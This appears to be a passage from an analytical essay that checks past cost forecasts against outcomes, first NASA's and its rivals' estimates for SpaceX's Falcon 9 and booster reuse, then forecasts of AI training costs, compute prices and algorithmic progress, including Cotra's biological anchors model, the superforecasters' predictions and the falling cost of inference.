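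Falcon 9 had already flown, in June 2010, when NASA made its estimate, so NASA was estimating the cost of an existing rocket. The $4.0 billion was meant to be what NASA would have spent developing it in the traditional way, and nobody knows whether that was wrong, because NASA never tried. It is therefore misleading to call this a forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten, as people often do. The $1.7 billion estimate is a fairer one to compare with SpaceX's spending, and it was still too high by a factor of 4.3, or nearly 6 if spending on Falcon 1 is left out.

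The two stages accounted for about $2.4 billion of the $4.0 billion "traditional" figure. The other $1.6 billion was for assembling the vehicle, programme support, the contractor's fee and a contingency fund. The contingency fund alone, at $741 million, was almost twice what SpaceX spent on its two rockets combined.

### What changed after a visit to SpaceX

NASA staff later visited SpaceX, reviewed the inputs with employees there, and learned that more of Falcon 9 came from Falcon 1 or off the shelf than they had assumed. They had also entered some weights in the wrong categories, such as structural parts under electronics. The total weight barely changed, from 45,600 to 45,586 pounds, but the estimate for the traditional approach fell from $3,977 million to $1,383 million. A new estimate for a fixed-price contract was $443 million.

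The published breakdowns make it possible to divide the tenfold gap into steps:

| Step | Result, $ million | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional approach | 3,977 | |
| Correct the inputs | 1,383 | 2.9 |
| Leave out fee, support and contingency | 900 | 1.5 |
| Assume a fixed-price contract and lean management | 443 | 2.0 |
| Reported spending, Falcon 1 included | 390 | 1.1 |

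Correcting the inputs made the biggest difference. The table understates the effect because the first estimate included one flight vehicle and the revised one included two. The original inputs were based on information from SpaceX, so either SpaceX or the estimators might have caused the mistakes. Someone could have found them without changing any equations.

The next two steps are more debatable. For its fixed-price estimate, NASA left out the fee, support and contingency. It also assumed no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management. These settings let the estimators represent a cheaply run project, but they had to decide beforehand that SpaceX would be one, which sceptics doubted.

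McAfee and colleagues reported that the commercial estimate came within 13 percent of the actual figure. This is weak evidence that NAFCOM could predict commercial costs, because NASA had published SpaceX's real spending in April 2011, four months before it presented the revised estimates. The size of the error also depends on which costs are compared. The revised inputs accounted for what Falcon 9 had inherited from Falcon 1, so the actual cost arguably shouldn't include Falcon 1. Without it, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5. The design and development part of the estimate alone, $299.9 million, almost exactly matches SpaceX's $300 million.

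A better test would have been to visit another company, correct the inputs and publish an estimate before anyone knew the final cost. The Falcon 9 revision still suggests that inspection is worthwhile, since it removed a nearly threefold error unrelated to how SpaceX managed its work.

### Why a record of government projects misled NASA

NAFCOM's database contained only government projects and no commercial ones. Even with the right inputs, its equations couldn't show how much cheaper the same hardware would be under a different contracting arrangement. The estimators had to guess at the difference using the management settings.

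SpaceX told NASA that its costs were low because it had a small workforce, less infrastructure and little subcontracting. It estimated that each dollar of work it subcontracted would cost $3 to $5 because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. In a database of projects with many layers of contractors, that extra cost looks like part of the price of a rocket. But SpaceX had an interest in this explanation, and NASA said it hadn't analysed the difference in detail.

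Incentives probably mattered too. Under a traditional "cost-plus" contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so it also pays for overruns. NASA instead supported Falcon 9 through its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, which began in 2005 to develop cargo delivery to the International Space Station. The programme paid SpaceX fixed amounts for reaching agreed milestones, and SpaceX had to cover any further costs.

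The X-33 was a weak precedent for this because NASA's industrial partners risked much less than it seemed. NASA had capped its own contribution at $912 million, and the partners had agreed to pay for overruns. But in 1999 GAO pointed out that they could recover some of their spending through overhead charges on other government contracts. It put the government's real share at $1.23 billion and industry's at $125 million, or 9 percent. By contrast, SpaceX supplied 53 percent of the investment in Falcon 9 and its Dragon cargo capsule from 2006 to 2011, contributing $454 million alongside NASA's $396 million, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

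Some people in government did expect this approach to save money. In 2009, before Falcon 9 first flew and before NASA ran its model, the Augustine committee reviewed NASA's human spaceflight plans and concluded that commercial crew transport carried some risk but might come sooner and cost less than a government system.

### What the established companies said about reuse

SpaceX's low prices soon affected its competitors. In 2013 SpaceX won every launch order for small satellites and Arianespace, the main European launch company, won none, according to a hearing at the French Assemblée nationale. In February 2014 Jean-Yves Le Gall, who had led Arianespace until the previous year, told the French Senate that Falcon 9 was significantly cheaper than Arianespace's Ariane 5 rocket. Behind the Black's *SpaceX’s Falcon 9 costs significantly less to launch than the Ariane 5* reported that an Ariane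 5 launch cost about $137 million per satellite.

Reuse was harder to judge, because nobody had yet landed the first stage of an orbital rocket and flown it again. At a 2013 symposium in Singapore, someone asked Arianespace's Richard Bowles how the company would compete with the $15 million launches that SpaceX was promising. He dismissed the idea as a dream. He was right to doubt the price. Five years later, SpaceX was reusing boosters but still advertised Falcon 9 at $62 million. Mora's *12 Years After Mocking SpaceX’s Reusable Rocket ‘Dream’* nevertheless treats the exchange as a famous misjudgement, because Arianespace's parent company, ArianeGroup, is now developing a reusable rocket of its own.

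Stéphane Israël, who succeeded Le Gall at Arianespace, made a more careful argument. According to Behind the Black, he said before the first successful landing in December 2015 that he expected SpaceX to recover a booster but saw three other problems. Refurbishment might cost more than building a new stage, customers might not trust a used rocket with a $200 million satellite, and the propellant needed for landing would reduce the payload. DiMascio's *Arianespace* reported that after the landing he maintained that reuse didn't make economic sense under Arianespace's business model.

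ULA doubted the economics of reuse. Its chief executive, Tory Bruno, told FlightGlobal that reusing the first stage might cut the price of a launch by 25 to 30 percent if reuse cost nothing. After including the cost of reuse, ULA calculated that a booster would need about 10 reuses to break even and about 15 to be worthwhile.

A little algebra shows how pessimistic that was. Let B be the cost of a new booster, n the number of times it flies, and c the cost of recovery, refurbishment and lost payload per flight, as a fraction of B. Ignoring one-off costs, each flight costs

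B/n + cB

compared with B for a booster that flies once. The two are equal when n = 1/(1 − c). If c is 0.5, the booster breaks even on its second flight. For it to take ten flights, c has to be 0.9, so that reusing a booster costs nearly as much as building another. In that case, unlimited reuse would save only a tenth of the booster's cost, or about 3 percent of the launch price on Bruno's figures.

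ULA may have included one-off costs, such as development and landing equipment, in which case c could be lower. But the break-even number depends heavily on assumptions that nobody outside SpaceX could check. The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012) was much more optimistic. It found that discarded hardware made up about 70 percent of the recurring cost of a launch, and suggested that a booster flying 50 to 100 times might save more than half.

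Early results did not contradict ULA. By about the start of 2020, SpaceX had flown 14 boosters of its latest type on 31 missions, according to Aviation Week. Two of the missions used Falcon Heavy, which has three boosters, so the average booster had flown 2.5 times. By ULA's calculation, SpaceX should still have been losing money on reuse. Shotwell said only that reuse saved "a lot of money", and SpaceX didn't publish its costs.

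In August 2025, however, one Falcon 9 booster made its thirtieth flight. Each of those flights accounts for about 3 percent of the cost of building the booster. SpaceX has far exceeded ULA's threshold, at least with its most heavily used boosters. We still can't tell from this how much SpaceX saves, though it would be strange to keep refurbishing boosters for a decade if building new ones were cheaper.

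Whether reuse saves money also depends on the number of launches each year. A company that launches ten times a year and uses each booster ten times needs only one new booster a year, but it still has to pay for the factory and the people who know how to build boosters. Israël may therefore have been right about Arianespace, which launched about a dozen rockets in 2015. SpaceX made 61 Falcon launches in 2022, exceeding the 48 a year that NASA had once promised for the Shuttle, and more than 130 in 2024. Most of these carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service, so SpaceX had created much of the demand that made reuse pay.

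ULA preferred to recover only the engines, which it considered the most expensive part of the booster. In 2015 it calculated that this scheme would save money from the second flight. Ten years later the scheme was still in development, and Bruno hoped for experimental flights in 2026 or 2027 (NASASpaceflight, 2025). The plan looked better on paper, but its low break-even point could not save ULA any money until the hardware flew.

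These companies were competing with SpaceX and talking to customers and governments, so their public statements may not have been their honest forecasts. In March 2016, ULA executive Tobey spoke openly about why the company had declined to bid against SpaceX for a military launch. ULA disavowed his comments and he resigned, even though much of the industry thought they were obviously true, according to Fortune (2016).

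### SpaceX was wrong in the other direction

SpaceX's own forecasts were consistently too optimistic. New Space Economy (2026) compared the dates SpaceX first announced with the actual dates, and found that new rockets and spacecraft typically took about three times as long as promised and arrived about three years late. For projects that SpaceX eventually completed, Musk's personal predictions were no worse than the company's official ones.

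| Forecast and year made | Target | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Falcon 1 launch (2004) | Mid-2004 | March 2006 | 21 months |
| First Falcon 9 launch (2005) | First half of 2007 | June 2010 | 38 months |
| First Falcon Heavy launch (2011) | 2013 | February 2018 | 55 months |
| First reuse of a booster (2015) | About 2016 | March 2017 | 9 months |
| Reusable parts of Falcon 9 (2009) | All stages | First stage only | Half right |
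| Falcon 9 launch price (2011) | Below $54 million | $62 million in 2018 | Wrong direction |
| Launch price SpaceX was promising (2013) | $15 million | $62 million in 2018 | Factor of 4 |
| Price per kg (2014) | Under $1,000 | $2,720 in 2018 | Factor of 2.7 or more |

The Falcon 1 row understates SpaceX's delay because it counts the 2006 launch, which failed. The rocket first reached orbit on its fourth attempt, in September 2008, more than four years after the original target.

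Shotwell's 2011 production forecast was also too optimistic. She told Congress that SpaceX would be able to build 10 to 12 Falcon 9s a year by 2013 and 20 by 2015. SpaceX launched three in 2013 and seven in 2015, and didn't reach 20 launches in a year until 2018. Launches are an imperfect measure of production capacity, but SpaceX had a long list of waiting customers and would presumably have launched more rockets if it could have built them.

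SpaceX's *Falcon 9 User's Guide* (2009) said that every stage was designed to be reusable, which would make the Falcon 9 family the world's first fully reusable launch vehicles. SpaceX did not refly a booster until 2017, and it still discards the upper stage. The price targets in the table that depended on reuse were therefore too optimistic. Advanced Television's *Will ESA ever learn?* (2014) reported that SpaceX was aiming for less than $1,000 per kilogram, and less than $500 once reuse was routine. The 2018 price was more than five times the $500 target.

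In May 2011, *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* (Musk, 2011) predicted that Falcon 9's performance would improve and its price would fall. Instead, the price rose 15 percent from $54 million by 2018, slightly more than inflation. But the first version of the rocket could lift only about 10,000 kg to low Earth orbit, less than half as much as the 2018 version, so the prediction held for the price per kilogram of capacity, which roughly halved.

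Musk wrote the statement because people doubted the costs and prices SpaceX was already reporting. Most of it covered work the company had done or signed contracts for, including a $300 million development cost and 12 cargo flights to the space station at a fixed average price of $133 million. These numbers held up well. NASA verified the development cost, and Zapata was still using $133 million per cargo flight in 2017. The statement ended with promises of much lower prices, which depended on full reuse, something SpaceX had not achieved. A forecaster who accepted the earlier numbers but was very skeptical of the promises would have been more accurate than SpaceX or most of its critics.

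## How well have forecasts of compute prices and training costs held up?

Nearly all forecasts of AI spending are about plans, like SpaceX's less reliable numbers, and the oldest one discussed here dates only from 2018. Still, enough of them had deadlines in 2024 or 2025 that we can begin to score them. Forecasters predicted the price of compute to within a factor of about four. They did worse on the cost of the largest training run, with forecasts both too high and too low, and much worse on how quickly researchers would learn to train with less compute.

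### What the largest run costs

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, has the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated the cost once by pricing the chip hours at rental rates of about $2 an hour, and again by spreading the chips' purchase price over their useful life and adding the cost of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

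That figure covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of several earlier models. It also found that the cost of final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. Growth may have slowed a little since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* used Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and found a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or about twofold a year. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, a run would have cost $1 billion by the spring of 2026. No public estimate shows a run that expensive, but the data cover only some models.

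Total spending on compute has risen much faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarterly rate equals about $40 billion a year, a ninetyfold increase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. This money also pays for experiments, smaller models and inference.

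### A trend that led to impossible bills

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown roughly elevenfold a year. OpenAI was describing past growth, but others extrapolated the trend and converted it into dollars. According to forecasters quoted by Hadshar, one such calculation put the cost of the largest run at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's entire budget. GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million, by OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of up to 2,000.

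Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did a similar exercise in 2022. They calculated that if the trend continued and the price of compute stayed constant, by 2026 the largest training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They correctly argued that the trend had to break soon.

The assumption of constant prices had little to do with the absurd result. If the price of compute had halved every two years instead, the bill would have been about a quarter as large by 2026, but compute that doubles every three and a half months would offset that reduction in seven months. The projection failed because compute grew more slowly than it assumed. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold a year, while Epoch AI's figures show growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years,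 that difference compounds to a factor of about 50.

In 2022 some forecasters correctly noted that the old trend in training costs had broken. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had cost only $4.6 million, while a run on the old trend would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion by 2021. Costs then followed a slower trend, but the cost of the largest run still rose from $4.6 million to $490 million in five years. The impossible bills projected from the old trend therefore did not mean that training costs were close to their ceiling.

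### Cotra's model, step by step

AI's closest equivalent to NASA's engineering estimates is a model that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It used four inputs to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she pictured as a system able to do almost any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research.

Cotra began with the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew this figure, so she used comparisons with biology, or "biological anchors". One assumed a network about as powerful as a human brain, and another counted all the computation in animal brains over evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she combined six of these anchors into a range spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

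Her second input was the price of compute. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. The third was willingness to spend, which she put at $1 billion for the largest run in 2025. She expected it to double about every two years after that, until it reached 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy. The last input was algorithmic progress. She assumed that better training methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

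Training becomes affordable in the first year when

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods

Because the requirement was a range, the answer was a probability for each year. It came to about 46 percent by 2050.

We can now check the left side for 2025. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it rises from 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying that by the forecast spending of $1 billion gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. This was a very good forecast, made when the largest models used about a thousandth as much compute. It was also partly lucky, because Cotra overestimated spending by a factor of 2 and underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of 2.6, and these errors almost cancelled.

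In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her starting figure for FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists three reasons: a newer chip was much better than the one Cotra had used, big companies paid less than the listed rental rates, and engineers had learned to keep chips busier. These reasons sound reasonable, but the new forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 3.7 times what xAI seems to have got. Allowing for inflation since 2020, the old figure was about 3 times too low and the new one about 3 times too high. Combined with the original $1 billion in spending, the new figure would have predicted a training run nearly eight times larger than Grok 4's. However, Cotra had by then become more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025, and a lower spending forecast would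 have reduced the predicted size of the run.

Hadshar, by contrast, used an estimate that Epoch AI had made by 2023 and judged that compute was already cheaper than even Cotra's revised forecast. The two comparisons probably disagree because they use different prices. A chip bought outright and run at full speed for years does more arithmetic per dollar than one rented by the hour and run at the speeds that real training allows. Cotra meant to forecast the second kind of price, so Grok 4 is probably the better test, although it is only one training run.

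### The input that nobody had studied

Cotra's model failed mainly on algorithmic progress. It assumed that the compute required would halve every two and a half years, which gives a fourfold gain between 2020 and 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three recent estimates, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. A threefold gain each year, which is within that range, comes to about 240-fold in five years, or 60 times Cotra's figure. The three estimates don't all measure the same thing (Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, derived theirs from the prices of running models), but even the slowest implies a gain of about 180-fold.

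Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model. The compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time for transformative AI, because researchers can directly optimise a narrow task like image recognition but could not yet do the same for transformative AI.

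Her error came partly from her judgement and partly from her evidence. A 16-month halving time would have given a gain of about 13-fold in five years, so her adjustment accounts for a factor of 3.4 in the error, and the choice of AlexNet as a guide accounts for the remaining factor of 18. NASA's cost model went wrong in a similar way when its database held only government rockets. The AlexNet record was also accurate, but it described a task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

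Readers had reason to doubt Cotra's estimates of algorithmic progress, because she wrote that she had "done very little research" on the topic and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Most of her effort went into the biological anchors.

### The 2026 retrospective and the replies to it

Blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) drew on John Crox's report card on a later version of the model. Alexander found that Cotra had expected "effective compute", the product of raw compute and algorithmic gains, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, with raw compute contributing a factor of 3.6 (the same as Cotra's forecast for the total, by coincidence) and algorithms a factor of 3.0. When Crox put the measured rates into the later model, its central date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

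Alexander thought Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but had left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Her spending forecast already included run length, though, because she was forecasting the cost of a run, and longer runs cost more. Length is a separate factor only if one measures spending by the chips a company owns.

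One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that a single bad input explained the result. The commenter suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. A reply that appears to be Alexander's said that she had little choice because only one suitable study existed, and that rounding its figure the other way would still have given a date far too late. The split above supports that reply on algorithms. The commenter responded that Cotra's 2022 update had moved the date earlier by changing several other assumptions, so she did have room to choose. The numbers can't settle this, because honest uncertainty and a wish to sound reasonable would produce the same numbers.

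David Schneider-Joseph raised a more technical objection, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to guess how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain to turn the brain's computation into a training requirement. She chose a factor of about 300, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though 20 years changes the requirement by a factor of 256 at her own rate of algorithmic progress. Very little therefore tied her starting point to 2020 in particular. If that is right, better growth rates would not have been enough to make the model reliable.

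Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had objected in advance that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. He counts the arrival around 2024 of models that use much more compute while answering as a modest change on a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring. That seems generous to Cotra's model, which had no term for inference. Once a company can get better answers by spending more on each one, the price of the training run is only part of the cost of reaching a given ability.

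Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her own range gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had criticised her for treating the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as single fixed values. Heiss and Morgenstern similarly tested only a narrow range of Shuttle flight rates.

### The superforecasters were too low on everything

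Two years after Cotra, 169 people forecast some of the same quantities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on various catastrophic risks. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Estimates for 2023 were already $60 million from Epoch AI and over $100 million from OpenAI.

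The superforecasters missed the growth rate by more than they missed the starting point. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. Their 2050 median was about $300 million, and xAI spent more than that in 2025.

Their errors also compounded, whereas Cotra's had cancelled out. Extended by a year at their own growth rates, their forecasts imply spending of $38 million and about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. Spending is too low by a factor of 13 and FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.2, so the implied compute is too low by a factor of 16. Hadshar found that they missed by more on the price question they actually answered, which was about retail chip prices. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate was already outside their 90 percent interval.

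Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Others expected a shortage of training text or pointed to spending cuts at Google and Meta. Several argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold down the cost of a training run, but developers used the savings to buy more compute. By contrast, the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition.

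The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics as well as cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

### Billion-dollar runs and billion-dollar clusters

People inside the industry made the opposite mistake. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. In 2024 he still expected a training run costing close to $1 billion that year, and runs costing up to $10 billion within the following two years. If he meant final training runs, the forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of 20.

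Amodei may not have been that far off. Cotra thought the most expensive run at any time would probably be unreleased and cost 2 to 8 times as much as the largest public run. If so, his error shrinks to a factor of between 2.5 and 10. OpenAI also spent around $17 billion on compute for all purposes in 2025, so $10 billion for one model and all the research behind it is possible. Amodei's wording was too vague to score more precisely. His company also needed investors who believed in such figures.

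In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest cluster, meaning the chips and the data centre that houses them, would draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars by 2026, then hundreds of billions by 2028. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so his price for a cluster of that size was about right. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not.

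A cluster costs far more than a single training run on it. If the equipment lasts five years and a run occupies all of it for three months, the run uses up a twentieth of the investment, so a run on a $38 billion cluster would cost about $1.9 billion. On the same assumptions, mistaking "$100 billion clusters" for $100 billion training runs overstates the cost of a run by a factor of 20.

Aschenbrenner multiplied inputs together much as Cotra had. He assumed that raw compute and algorithms would each improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or a combined tenfold a year, close to the 10.7 that Alexander reported. He had four more years of data than Cotra and mostly extended the trends in it.

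| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended by others | Largest run, 2023–24 | $200 billion | Over $100 million (2023) | Up to 2,000, too high |
| Lohn and Musser (2022), same trend | Largest run, 2026 | US annual output | $490 million (2025) | Over 40,000, too high |
| Cotra (2020) | Largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2.0, too high |
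| Cotra (2020) | FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6, too low |
| Cotra (2022) | FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7, too high |
| Cotra (2020) | Algorithmic gain, 2020–25 | 4-fold | About 240-fold | 60, too low |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Largest run, 2024 | $35 million | $60 million to over $100 million (2023) | 1.7 to 2.9 or more, too low |
| Superforecasters (2022) | FLOP per dollar, 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 1.5 or more, too low |
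| Amodei (2023) | Costliest model, 2025 | $10 billion | $490 million, final run only | Up to 20, too high |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | One-gigawatt cluster, 2026 | Tens of billions | $38 billion | In range |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Largest run by 2027 | Over $1 billion | $490 million so far | Open |
| Epoch AI (February 2026) | Big cloud companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | 1.01, too low |

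Few people believed the extrapolations in the first two rows, so those rows show how far a trend can mislead more than how badly anyone forecast. The forecast in the last row, from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), was the easiest to get right because it covered only the next few months and the companies had already ordered much of the equipment. Most of the outcomes are based on Grok 4. If another company secretly trained something much larger in 2025, Amodei did better than the table suggests and the superforecasters did even worse.

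### Does AI have the Shuttle's volume problem?

None of these forecasts includes the number of customers, yet low volume could raise the cost of an AI answer just as it raised the Shuttle's cost per flight. Epoch AI estimates that a $38 billion data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the investment adds $7.6 billion a year, so roughly 89 percent of the annual cost is fixed, about the same share as for the Shuttle. Even if running costs fall in proportion to use, each answer costs about 1.9 times as much at half capacity as at full capacity. The Shuttle flew a tenth of its planned flights, and at a tenth of capacity each answer would cost 9 times as much.

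So far the shortage has been of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that demand exceeded capacity and that Anthropic had capped usage at peak hours. A source told Axios that Anthropic also schedules training around those peaks to reduce costs. SpaceX similarly filled its rockets with Starlink satellites. Both companies can use capacity for their own work when customers don't need it, but NASA had no comparable work for the Shuttle.

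Spreading the cost of training over users has also been easy for the most popular products. ChatGPT was handling over three billion messages a day by August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's, spread over a year of that traffic, adds less than a twentieth of a cent to each message. But the final run is a small part of the bill. Dividing all of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending by the same number of messages gives about 1.5 cents a message, over 30 times as much. This slightly overstates the average cost, since OpenAI also sells its models to other businesses. A developer with the same training bill and a hundredth of the users would have to recover nearly 5 cents a message for the final run alone, then recover the cost of another run when a better model replaced the first.

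AI companies, like NASA, have built ahead of demand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year when it announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Lenders arranged much of the money before sales took off. Paying customers followed, whereas NASA had only lists of satellites that people hoped to launch. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

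They also need many more of them. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter rate total about $90 billion a year, which would take most of that revenue. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of work that the world's AI chips could do for agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, so usage has to grow at a similar pace to keep the chips busy.

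If demand stalled while new data centres kept opening, the average cost of an answer would rise. Amodei seems aware of this danger, since Axios reported that he had signalled he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much compute. Data centre owners could at least rent out their idle chips or train more models on them, whereas NASA could not rent out a grounded orbiter or put it to other use.

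## How fast does a given level of AI performance get cheaper?

Cheaper chips are only a small part of what makes AI cheaper. Hardware of a given performance costs about 30 percent less each year, according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, while the price of reaching a given exam score has fallen much faster. Three studies from 2026 estimate that this price falls by 13-fold, 5- to 10-fold and 1.7-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a price takes about five years to fall as far as it does in one year at the fastest. The estimates differ mostly because the studies measure different things.

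### The cheapest way to reach a score

The 13-fold figure comes from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch found the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. At 13-fold a year, the twentyfold drop in launch prices from the Shuttle to Falcon 9 would have taken 14 months.

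Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, or 725 times less. The price fell about 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months, to about $0.006.

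This is partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Epoch AI found that they fell about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

A forecaster who applies the average rate to everything will therefore err in both directions. If the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the price falls about 350-fold, twice the 169-fold fall that the average implies. If the rate then stays at 4.7-fold a year, the price falls only 22-fold over the next two years, and the average overstates the fall by a factor of nearly 8.

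The decline also comes in jumps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could* (2026) reported that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A measurement taken that spring would have shown almost no decline.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues fitted an equation to the cost of running a whole test, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and Epoch AI's token counts:

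log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which cost changes at a fixed score. The equation uses the log-odds of the score, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), so going from 90 to 95 percent counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 55 percent.

The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The software figure is very weak evidence on its own, because it rests on only 13 data points and its 90 percent interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half.

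To estimate the contribution of algorithms, they used only the downloadable models, whose prices should stay close to costs. The cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year for these models. A 30 percent annual fall in hardware costs is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and dividing it out leaves the part due to algorithms:

4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2

For the mathematics problems, the factor is 3.3. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest of the price decline among all models (a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on mathematics) to stronger competition.

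"Algorithms" here means everything apart from hardware and competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes several of these improvements. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason in fewer words, and write software that does less work for each token. Some of these savings require extra training. A developer can spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run, so the threefold gain in running models doesn't have to match the rate at which training gets cheaper.

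The threefold figure also depends on leaving out poor-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every downloadable model, GPQA Diamond costs fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone should have delivered. They think this is because developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. That seems plausible, but it means the threefold rate describes the best-value models, not the typical one.

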